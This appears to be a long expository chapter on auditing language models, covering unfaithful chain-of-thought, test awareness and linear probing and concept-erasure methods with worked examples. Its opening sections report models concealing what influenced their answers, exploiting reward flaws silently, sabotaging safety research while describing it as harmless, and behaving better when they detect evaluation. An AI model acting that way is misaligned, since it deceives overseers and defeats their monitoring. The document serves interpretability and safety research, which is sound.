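One way to investigate why a model rejected Emily is to ask it. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, called a chain of thought, but this may not accurately record how the model reached its decision.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested whether models' explanations mention what influenced their answers. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions, preceded by worked examples. In one version, they reordered the options in the examples so that the right answer was always (A). If a model then switched its answer to (A), the ordering must have influenced it, and a faithful explanation would mention that. Across 13 kinds of task, biasing prompts like this reduced accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported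 the biased answers, and only one mentioned the influence. The rest justified the wrong option on other grounds.

Newer models trained to reason at length before they answer still often leave out of their reasoning what influenced their answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design, asking each question twice, the second time with a hint such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers trained models in environments with a flaw in the scoring. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in five of the six environments they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

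The researchers could detect omissions in these experiments because they had planted the influence and knew what to look for. A paired-prompt audit can also reveal an omission in the rejected applicant's case. If changing Emily to Daniel reverses the verdict, but the explanation mentions only her limited experience, the explanation has omitted the influence of the name.

Models do better when asked whether an earlier statement of theirs was true. After GPT-4o answered under pressure, Ren and colleagues used a prompt that took it out of its role and asked about what it had just said. Its replies matched MASK's classification of honest answers and lies in 83.6% of cases, excluding evasive answers. But a model can answer this question by checking the statement against what it knows about the world, without any insight into why it made the statement. Explaining a rejection would require that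 kind of insight.

The evidence from 2026 on written reasoning is mixed. AISI tested whether models would sabotage safety research. In cases where a model continued sabotage already under way, Claude Mythos Preview reasoned about the sabotage while presenting its work as harmless 65% of the time, compared with 5% to 8% for two earlier models. Its written reasoning revealed sabotage that its account of the work concealed. In the cybersecurity incident, by contrast, the reasoning itself was unreliable. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often concluded that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so.

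Written reasoning may also become less informative as models depend on it less. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make models possible to oversee are weakening, including their dependence on writing things down. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve, without writing any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for previously tested models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Judges that read the chain of thought to detect lies depend on the relevant steps appearing there, which is becoming harder to assume on shorter tasks.

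### What an audit can miss

An audit covers only the kinds of prompt that the researcher tries. Suppose that changing the name on 1,000 randomly chosen CVs never changes the model's verdict. If the true rate of changes were p, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 0.3%. The researcher can therefore be fairly confident that the name changes fewer than three verdicts in a thousand for CVs and instructions like those tested, but not for a different job, a different language or a longer prompt. Karvonen and Marks found in 2025, for instance, that adding realistic details about the employer revealed hiring biases that had not appeared with simpler prompts.

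Even a perfect record on every relevant prompt would not show how a model reaches its outputs. Suppose one model for screening job applicants ignores gender, while another lowers women's scores by five points and then adds five points back because its instructions mention discrimination law. Their verdicts are identical until an employer deletes that line from the instructions. Tamkin and colleagues reduced discrimination in Claude 2.0 with a similar line, but the outputs could not show whether the model had stopped using race and gender or was compensating for them. Testing the model under many different instructions would help, but the researcher has to guess which changes matter.

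The newest difficulty is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. 凤凰网 reports that in 96% of runs of one AISI pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no recognition of tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

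Telling a model that it is being tested can change its behaviour a lot or very little, depending on the model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that offered an easy way to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The line reduced cheating by Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%, but cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If it holds up, a test that Fable 5.2 recognises could understate how often it cheats by a factor of about five.

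Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the evaluation moved the results substantially in one direction, and telling it an incorrect purpose moved them substantially in the other. A model's beliefs about what a test is for seem to affect its behaviour more than whether it recognises the test.

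This complicates fairness audits. A prompt that introduces "a 30-year-old white female accountant", as one of Tamkin and colleagues' did, makes its purpose easy to guess. Pairing prompts doesn't solve the problem, because a model that detects a fairness test in both can treat both applicants alike, which hides a gap that remains in real use. Researchers could check for this by running the audit with and without a sentence that states its purpose. If the gap between Emily and Daniel shrinks when the sentence is included, the model's fairness depends partly on detecting a test. If nothing changes, either the model doesn't adjust its verdicts when it detects a test, or it had already detected this one without the sentence.

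Outputs alone can't always show whether a model suspects it is being tested, because it may not write down its suspicions. In April 2026, Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reported that Anthropic's researchers had examined the internals of Mythos Preview during behavioural tests. In about 29% of the transcripts, they found signs that the model suspected a test, even though it had written nothing to suggest this.

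## How is a concept found in a model's activations?

Researchers can look for a belief or a suspicion in a model's activations even when it doesn't appear in the model's output. They collect examples that differ in the concept, record activations at a chosen token and layer, fit a direction that separates the examples, and score new text along that direction. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, call this "input reading". They distinguish it from methods that start from either the outputs a researcher wants or features that an algorithm finds without being given a concept to look for.

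The procedure grew out of research on image classifiers. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), Kim and colleagues introduced the concept activation vector. To find the vector for "striped", a researcher gives a trained image classifier pictures of striped things and random pictures, records the activations at one layer, and fits a linear classifier that separates the two sets. The vector is the direction in which the linear classifier's "striped" score rises fastest. Because the examples define the concept, a researcher can choose it after the network has been trained.

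Kim and colleagues used the vector to test what a prediction is sensitive to. Let z(h) be the network's score for "zebra" as a function of the activation h, and v the vector for "striped". In the formulas that *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives for the method, the sensitivity for one picture is

S = ∇z(h) · v

which is how fast the zebra score rises as the activation moves along v. The final score is the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive, so 80 out of 100 would give 0.8. The methods for language models keep the idea of defining a concept by examples, with sentences in place of pictures, but they mostly use the direction itself to measure the concept in new text.

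### Choosing the examples, the token and the layer

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for truth in Meta's LLaMA-2 models using lists of short statements. Each list followed one template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", so that little varied except truth. However, true statements of this kind are also more probable as text. In LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability the model gave it was 0.85. For negated statements it was −0.63, because the model rates "France" as the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in". Training on both lists together makes the fitted direction less likely to represent probability instead of truth.

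In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026) wanted to detect whether a model's own answers to trivia questions were correct. Correct answers may differ from wrong ones in length or phrasing, and a probe could learn those differences instead of correctness. So they added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether the added word was right. They used equal numbers of correct answers marked "True", correct answers marked "False", wrong answers marked "True" and wrong answers marked "False". Short answers were then no more likely than long ones to be followed by the right word, so length did not help the probe.

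The next decision is which activations to read, and Marks and Tegmark made it by experiment. They gave a model the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada", followed by "This statement is:", and ran it again with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". Then they copied individual activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run and measured how far each copy shifted the prediction from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Three groups of activations had a large effect: those over the city's name, those over the statement's last word and full stop, and those near the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. Marks and Tegmark took the second group to hold the model's representation of whether the statement was true. In LLaMA-2-13B they read the activation over the full stop at layer 15.

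Reading the activations one token earlier, at the last word of the statement, can obscure the difference between true and false statements. The largest differences between activations there sometimes reflected the word itself, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Fitting a direction relies on the linear representation hypothesis. In the form that made it popular in 2022, the hypothesis is that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which all the features a network uses are linear, from a weak version, in which some are.

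The strong version of the hypothesis is false. For example, some language models represent the days of the week around a circle. A single direction can't tell all the days apart, because a direction that points at Monday gives Sunday and Tuesday the same reading. But this may count against only a narrow form of the hypothesis. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) cites a clarification by Olah and Jermyn, who hold that the hypothesis is about whether features add and scale like vectors, and that a feature may have more than one dimension.

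The weak version has plenty of support, but it is almost impossible to refute. Lee and colleagues point out that finding one linear feature in one model does not show that another feature is linear, or that the same feature is linear in another model. They argue that a claim of linearity is well defined only for a particular model, layer, feature and dataset.

Linear probes can miss information that a model represents linearly if researchers look for the wrong concept. One example is a small model trained on records of Othello, a board game played with black and white discs. Linear probes trained to tell black discs from white ones were right only 62% to 75% of the time, which could be mistaken for evidence of a non-linear representation. Accuracy rose to 99% when researchers relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. Because the players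 alternate, "mine" means black on one move and white on the next, so no fixed direction for "mine" can also represent "black".

For a probe to work, the hypothesis needs to hold only in the sense that some direction gives readings that track the concept. The model doesn't have to use that direction. Walker, Humayun and colleagues note in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) that a later layer can map two neatly separated groups of activations to the same point, which erases the difference before it reaches the output.

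### Three ways to fit a direction

Suppose we have activations for some true and some false statements. Let μ₁ be the average activation of the true ones and μ₀ the average of the false ones. The simplest method, difference of means, takes the vector from one average to the other:

w = μ₁ − μ₀

Linear discriminant analysis corrects this vector for the way activations vary within each class:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

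Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each entry of the activation varies around its class average and how the entries vary together. If the entries vary independently, multiplying by Σ⁻¹ divides each entry of the difference by its variance.

Logistic regression doesn't start from averages. It turns a reading into a probability,

p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b))

and adjusts w and the constant b to make the labels as probable as possible. With y = 1 for a true statement and y = 0 for a false one, it minimises

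−Σᵢ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖²

where Σᵢ means a sum over the statements. The last term is an optional penalty on large weights, and λ sets its strength.

These methods can disagree badly, even in two dimensions. Let the average true statement have the activation (1, 2) and the average false one (−1, −2). Within each class, the first entry has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 16, and the two vary independently and follow normal distributions. Then

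difference of means: w = (1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4)

discriminant analysis: w = (2/1, 4/16) = (2, 0.25)

For normally distributed readings, the AUROC depends on the gap between the two classes' average readings and the variance of the readings within a class:

AUROC = Φ(gap/√(2 × variance))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The two directions give

| | Gap | Variance | AUROC |
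|---|---|---|---|
| **Difference of means** | 2 × 2 + 4 × 4 = 20 | 2² × 1 + 4² × 16 = 260 | Φ(0.88) ≈ 0.81 |
| **Discriminant analysis** | 2 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 5 | 2² × 1 + 0.25² × 16 = 5 | Φ(1.58) ≈ 0.94 |

The averages are further apart in the second entry than in the first, so difference of means gives the second entry twice the weight. But the second entry is much noisier, and it contributes 256 of the 260 units of variance in the reading. Using the first entry alone would give an AUROC of 0.92. Discriminant analysis gives the second entry a small weight, which keeps the little information it holds.

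The choice of method can change whether a new statement is classified as true or false. For a statement with activation (1, −2), difference of means gives a reading of 2 − 8 = −6, which suggests it is false, while discriminant analysis gives 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, which suggests it is true. Zero works as the threshold here because the average activations for true and false statements lie at equal distances on opposite sides of the origin. In general, the researcher has to subtract the average activation first or choose a threshold.

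Logistic regression gives the same result as discriminant analysis in this example. When both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance and are equally common, the log odds that a statement is true are 2h₁ + 0.25h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the two entries, so logistic regression with unlimited data and no penalty finds the weights (2, 0.25). It also converts the reading of 1.5 to a probability of about 82% that the statement is true.

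### Which direction is the concept's own?

The direction that best detects truth can differ from the direction in which activations shift between false and true statements. Adding (2, 4) to the average activations for false statements gives the average for true ones, but adding a multiple of (2, 0.25) never does. Marks and Tegmark give this as a reason to prefer difference of means. If another feature overlaps with truth, logistic regression tilts its direction to avoid the interference, which makes it a good classifier but a poor estimate of the truth direction. They apply the covariance correction only to new statements from the same dataset as the training statements.

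Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, give a more general reason to distinguish a difference of means from a probe's weights. A difference of means is a step from one point to another, whereas a probe's weights are a rule for turning activations into numbers. Both are lists of the same length, but they behave differently when the units change. If we divide the second entry of every activation in the example by 4, the difference of means goes from (2, 4) to (2, 1). The second weight must be multiplied by 4 to give the same readings as before, so the weights go from (2, 0.25) to (2, 1).

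In the new units, difference of means and discriminant analysis agree. The change of units raises the AUROC of difference of means from 0.81 to 0.94, although the model is the same. Discriminant analysis gets 0.94 in either set of units. How well difference of means works as a detector therefore depends partly on how the researcher scaled the activations.

Real activations have thousands of entries, which makes Σ hard to estimate. With 4,096 entries it contains about 8.4 million distinct numbers. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, work out what goes wrong in a related method, linear regression, which predicts a quantity such as a person's year of birth. They rotate the activations so that their coordinates are uncorrelated. The weight on each coordinate is then

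weight = c/(s² + λ/n)

where c is the coordinate's covariance with the target in the data, s² its variance, n the number of examples and λ the strength of the penalty.

Without a penalty, coordinates that barely vary can dominate the weights. Suppose there are 10,000 examples, the target has a standard deviation of 1, and two coordinates are unrelated to it. Chance still gives each coordinate a small covariance with the target, typically about s/100, where s is the coordinate's standard deviation. The resulting weight is about 0.01 for a coordinate with s = 1 and about 10 for one with s = 0.001. Setting λ to 100 leaves the first weight almost unchanged and cuts the second to about 0.001.

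In Llama-2-7B, the unpenalised probe fitted people's birth years much more closely than the penalised one, but shifting activations along the unpenalised probe's direction barely changed the model's answers. As the penalty grows, the fitted direction approaches the direction of covariance with the target, which is the difference of means for two classes of equal size. A researcher can therefore use the penalty to choose a compromise between the two directions in the worked example.

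There are other ways to fit a probe. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) groups difference of means with the support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, because both rely on the geometry of the activations. It calls logistic regression "statistics-based". The two categories overlap, though, since logistic regression without a penalty also converges to the widest-margin boundary when a flat boundary can separate the classes perfectly.

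A probe can also be a small neural network, which isn't limited to one direction. Bhandari and colleagues trained such networks on three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. On held-out trivia questions, the networks reached AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.76, compared with 0.61 to 0.71 for the best linear probes. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that one direction misses part of the information about correctness. Their design may exaggerate the gap, because the probe has to detect whether the added word matches the answer's correctness. A non-linear probe can combine those two facts itself, but a linear probe succeeds only if the model has already combined them, much as a linear probe can detect black discs only if the Othello model has combined "mine" with whose turn it is.

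### Linear artificial tomography

All these methods need labels, and people can't label statements whose truth they don't know. Zou and colleagues therefore fit most of their directions without labels, using a method they named linear artificial tomography, after brain scanning.

Researchers put each example into a template that asks about the concept, like the truthfulness prompts described earlier, and record the activation at the last token. They then divide the examples into pairs, with between 5 and 128 pairs usually being enough. For each pair, they subtract one activation from the other and scale the difference to a fixed length. Next, they use principal component analysis to find the direction along which these differences vary most. This direction, the first principal component, is called the "reading vector". A new example's score is the dot product of its activation and the reading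 vector.

For something the model does, such as being honest, they instead run the same text under two contrasting instructions, such as the honest and dishonest roles described earlier. They take the difference between the two sets of activations at every token of the response, so a 40-token response gives 40 differences. They also reverse the sign of every second difference, because principal component analysis normally begins by subtracting the average. If every difference ran from dishonest to honest, that step would remove the shared direction they are looking for.

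The method depends on the concept being the biggest difference within the pairs. If each pair in the two-dimensional example contains a true and a false statement that match in every other way, every difference is (2, 4) or (−2, −4), and the first principal component lies exactly along the difference of means. With random pairs, most of the variation in the differences comes from the noisy second entry. Without the scaling step, the first principal component then lies roughly along (1, 9), and its AUROC is 0.77, lower than that of any other method in the example.

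Zou and colleagues found that random pairs often worked well. But they used very few examples compared with the number of entries in an activation. They report that a small fraction of runs did much worse than average because the first component captured a superficial feature that the sample happened to contain, rather than the concept.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find truth in a model's activations by using logical consistency instead of labels. They relied on the rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true, because they expected few other features of a model to obey it.

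Contrast-consistent search turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records the model's activation for each text, then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation and the average "No" activation from each "No" activation. Without this step, a probe could be perfectly consistent by detecting the final word and treating every "Yes" text as true, even when "Yes" is the wrong answer.

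A probe of the same form as logistic regression then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average over all questions of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by answering 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalises the probe unless one of the probabilities is close to zero. If p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, the loss is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The probability that the answer is "Yes" is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.85 in the first example.

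Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probes were right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, after a correction for their bias towards particular words, were right 67.2% of the time, and logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%. For one model, UnifiedQA, starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions reduced the accuracy of its answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of the probes went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

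### What else satisfies the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the logical rule does not single out knowledge. Take any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, and let f be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. A probe that gives p⁺ = f and p⁻ = 1 − f has a loss of

[f − (1 − (1 − f))]² + [min(f, 1 − f)]² = 0

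This probe outputs "Yes" for every question about animals and "No" for all the others, and no probe can have a lower loss. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that such a probe could be linear, so Farquhar and colleagues used experiments to investigate this.

The researchers used the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla and film reviews, with "positive" and "negative" as the two possible answers. With ordinary prompts, methods that use no labels classified the reviews well. Then the researchers added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. Principal component analysis mostly separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts instead, and so did many of the contrast-consistent probes, some of them perfectly.

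In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of someone called Alice, and the probes predicted what she thought of the film. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that these probes might have detected only whether Alice's word matched the answer at the end, rather than her opinion. In another experiment, the prompts explained that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. The contrast-consistent probes differed only in their random starting values, but almost half gave Alice's wrong answers about companies and the rest gave the right ones.

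The subtraction step has a similar weakness. It removes the largest difference between the two texts, which is their final word, but *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the next largest difference may not reflect knowledge.

Burns has suggested that a model may contain only a few features that behave like truth, so that researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what many different people believe, and each person's beliefs are roughly consistent.

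This objection defeats the claim that logical consistency identifies knowledge. The probes could still work when truth is the most prominent difference between the paired texts, as it may have been in many of the original tests, but in those cases the consistency rule contributes little. In the original results, a method that ignored consistency and took the first principal component of the differences between the paired texts was about 97% to 98% as effective.

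### Where the labels come back in

Methods "without labels" fit the direction without them, but researchers still use labels to decide which end of it means "true". A principal component has no preferred sign, so Zou and colleagues choose one using labelled examples. Contrast-consistent search has the same ambiguity, because a probe that swaps true and false throughout is just as consistent. Burns and colleagues score each probe both ways on the labelled test questions and report the higher accuracy, so a probe that scores 30% is reported as 70%. They also describe a way to choose the sign without labels, in principle. If a probe sorts statements into a true group and a false group, joining one from each with "and" produces a false statement, so the group the probe puts it in is the false one.

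*Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) notes that researchers train these probes without labels but use labels to measure their accuracy. If they then keep the template, token or layer for which the probe is most accurate, the labels have helped to choose the direction.

These choices can matter a great deal. When Zou and colleagues tested LLaMA-2-Chat-13B on TruthfulQA, one set of training examples gave 54.2% accuracy at the layer they had picked using those examples' labels, and 64.2% at the layer that scored highest on the test.

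The choice of token affects how much a misleading prompt lowers accuracy. In another test of the same model on TruthfulQA, they added a remark in which the user suggested a random answer. Accuracy fell from 49.7% to 37.8% when they read the last token of the prompt, but only from 56.8% to 56.2% when they read the token "truth" in "truthfulness". A direction fitted at one token may also not work at another. Bhandari and colleagues applied probes trained at an added word, "True" or "False", to the end of the answer with no word added. The probes still worked on Google's Gemma-2-2b but did little or no better than chance on the other two models.

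Templates are the hardest choice to justify, because nothing in the methods favours one over another. Farquhar and colleagues tried three on TruthfulQA with Chinchilla. The first was just a question about whether the answer was true. The second added instructions to interpret the question literally and avoid common myths, and the third had the same instructions, addressed to a fictional Professor Smith. The longer templates produced more accurate probes, but finding this out required checking against the labels.

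Searching through many combinations can also produce an impressive result by luck. Suppose a researcher tries 40 layers, three tokens and three templates, which makes 360 directions, and scores each on 25 labelled examples, choosing whichever sign does better. If every direction did no better than a coin toss, and their scores were independent, there would be about a 77% chance that at least one got 20 or more examples right. Real directions from neighbouring layers are similar, so the true chance would be lower, but the best score would still overstate the method's accuracy. Bhandari and colleagues avoid this by choosing each probe's layer on one set of labelled questions and keeping it for every later test.

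## Does the model use the concept that a probe finds?

Suppose a probe correctly predicts applicants' gender from a screening model's activations for 95% of the CVs it was not trained on. This might support three claims, each stronger than the last. Gender is decodable if some classifier can predict it from the activations. The model represents gender if the model itself infers the applicant's gender and encodes it in its activations. The model uses gender if its decisions depend on the inferred gender.

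High accuracy shows only that gender can be decoded from the activations. The applicant's name is in the text, so the probe might detect "Emily" in the activation and learn from its own training data that people called Emily are usually women. In that case, the model itself might never have classified the applicant by gender. Even if the model does represent gender, it may do so only because this helps it choose between "he" and "she", and the representation may not affect its verdicts.

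### What a probe can learn for itself

As long as activations preserve the text, a powerful enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to check for this. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to predict which of 45 parts of speech each word was. For comparison, they created a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

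| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Linear** | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| **Neural network, 1,000 hidden units** | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| **Neural network, 10 hidden units** | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

On the real task the probes are practically tied. But the large network memorises words so well that its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents their parts of speech. Considering selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make individual words easier to recognise.

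Other researchers have questioned what the control task measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the task doesn't resemble natural language, because "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one label in the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, 19.80 points below its score on the real one. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. A high control score may partly reflect how clearly the activations identify each word, as well as how much the probe can memorise.

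Random labels also don't reveal whether a probe has learned a correlated cue. Barez and colleagues take high selectivity as a sign that activations encode the property. But a probe that tracked plausibility could be just as selective as one that tracked truth, since neither would do well on random labels. To detect such a cue, a researcher needs a control designed around it.

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), researchers copied activations from a model's chain of thought into another run and trained probes to predict which copies would recover the answer. Activations from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could beat guessing by detecting only an activation's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. A control probe could still learn that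 early activations do better, but nothing else about success. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

The same method would work for the gender probe. If most of the nurses in the data are women and most of the engineers are men, the researcher can shuffle the gender labels among the nurses and, separately, among the engineers. If the probe trained on the true labels does no better than one trained on the shuffled labels, it has probably learned only to recognise occupations.

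### Changing the activation

Controls like these make it more credible that a model represents a concept, but they can't show that it uses it. For that, researchers change the activation and see what happens to the output. Zou and colleagues do this mainly by adding a direction or projecting it out. If h is the activation and v the direction, then

steering: h′ = h + αv

projection: h′ = h − (h·v/‖v‖²)v

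where α sets the strength of the change, and a negative α suppresses the concept. Take applicant A from earlier, whose activation was (2, −1, 3) and whose reading along the "qualified" direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) was 3.6. Steering with α = 2 gives (3.2, −1, 4.6), which raises the reading to 5.6. Projection gives (−0.16, −1, 0.12), which has a reading of zero. Projection gives every other applicant a reading of zero too, so later layers can no longer tell applicants apart along this direction.

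Zou and colleagues propose four tests of a direction, and recommend combining them:

| Test | What the researcher does | What a positive result should show |
|---|---|---|
| **Correlation** | Predicts the concept from readings, including on new kinds of data | The readings vary with the concept |
| **Manipulation** | Adds or subtracts the direction | The direction affects the output |
| **Removal** | Projects the direction out and measures the loss of performance | The model needs the direction |
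| **Recovery** | Removes the concept completely, then puts the direction back | The direction is sufficient |

*Representation Engineering: A Top-Down Approach to AI Transparency* calls the removal test "termination" and compares it to brain lesion studies. The recovery test resembles rescue experiments in genetics, where researchers restore a missing gene to see whether the organism recovers.

They tried the first three tests on the concept of utility, roughly how good a situation is for the person in it. They used several methods to fit directions in LLaMA-2-Chat-13B from pairs of short scenarios, one better than the other. For the correlation test, they measured how often each direction's readings picked out the better scenario. For manipulation, they cut 250 scenarios off in the middle and had the model write the next 40 tokens, once with the direction added and once with it subtracted.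 A separate sentiment model then judged whether adding the direction had produced the more positive continuation. For removal, they projected the direction out and measured the drop in accuracy.

Logistic regression gave the most accurate direction, but adding or subtracting it changed the model's behaviour little or not at all. The "prompt difference" direction predicted and steered well, but removing it caused no noticeable drop in accuracy. Difference of means did best across the three tests, and principal component analysis also did well on all three.

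The two-dimensional example from the previous section suggests why the best detector can be bad at steering. Adding the difference of means to the average false statement, (−1, −2), gives the average true one, (1, 2). A step of the same length from the same point along the discriminant direction, which logistic regression also finds, leads to about (3.4, −1.4). The first entry is then 2.4 standard deviations above the average for true statements, while the second is still close to the average for false ones. There is no particular reason to expect later layers to process such an activation as they would a true statement.

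The manipulation test also has a weakness, because it uses positive tone as a proxy for utility. A direction that made the model write more cheerfully would pass the test even if it had nothing to do with how good the situation was.

Zou and colleagues also steered models towards honesty on TruthfulQA, a more direct test of what they wanted to change. Adding a fixed direction raised the accuracy of LLaMA-2-Chat-13B from 35.9% to 42.4%. Accuracy reached 54.0% when they calculated a new direction for each question from the difference in activations between a prompt asking for a truthful answer and one asking for an untruthful answer. They argue that a reading method deserves more trust if its directions also control the output. This is reasonable, but steering can show only that the model responds to a change along the direction. The removal test is needed to check whether the model relies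 on that direction when nobody is steering it.

### Removing a concept completely

Projecting out one direction often leaves a concept decodable. In the two-dimensional example, the discriminant direction (2, 0.25) detects truth with an AUROC of 0.94. After a researcher projects it out, activations can still vary along the perpendicular direction (−0.25, 2). The average readings of true and false statements along it differ by 7.5, and the variance within each class is about 64. By the formula used earlier, a new probe could still detect truth with an AUROC of Φ(7.5/√128) ≈ 0.75.

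*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) deals with this using a repeated procedure, iterative nullspace projection. The researcher first trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, then projects every activation h onto the classifier's null space, which is the set of vectors that its weights W map to zero. If P is the projection, then W(Ph) = 0 for every h, so the classifier can no longer predict the concept. The researcher trains a new classifier on the projected activations, projects again, and stops when no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common answer.

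They applied the method to GloVe, which gives each word a fixed vector, using words with strong male or female associations. At first, a linear classifier identified the gender association of every word correctly. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3%, about chance. But a small neural network trained on the same edited vectors still classified 85.0% of the words correctly.

Much of this repetition is unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection based on the difference of means hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method, and changed the rest of the space less. *LEACE* (2023) explains why one projection can be enough. It proves that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess, as measured by any convex loss, if and only if every class has the same average activation. Equal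 averages are sufficient because replacing every activation with its class average never raises a linear classifier's average convex loss. If those averages are identical, the classifier then gives the same output for every input, which is a constant guess.

There are many ways to make the averages equal, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the activations least. For a concept with two classes, its formula reduces to

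h′ = h − [w·(h − μ)/(w·δ)] δ

where δ is the difference of means, w = Σ⁻¹δ is the discriminant direction and μ is the average of all activations. LEACE measures the concept along the discriminant direction, where the reading is least noisy, and then corrects the activation along the difference of means. In the example, w = (2, 0.25), δ = (2, 4) and μ = (0, 0). The activation (1, −2) has a reading of 1.5, and w·δ = 5, so LEACE subtracts 0.3 × (2, 4) and gets (0.4, −3.2).

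LEACE and projecting out the difference of means both make the average activations for true and false statements equal. With equally many true and false statements, LEACE moves activations by an average squared distance of 9, while projection moves them by 18. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the two methods give the same result when the activations have an average of zero and their entries are uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1.

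### Testing what BERT needs

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used iterative nullspace projection to find out what information BERT needs to predict words. They removed one grammatical property at a time from its last layer and measured the effect on its predictions. Since any damage to an activation might reduce accuracy, they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. These are the results for four of the six properties, in a setting where BERT could see the word it had to predict:

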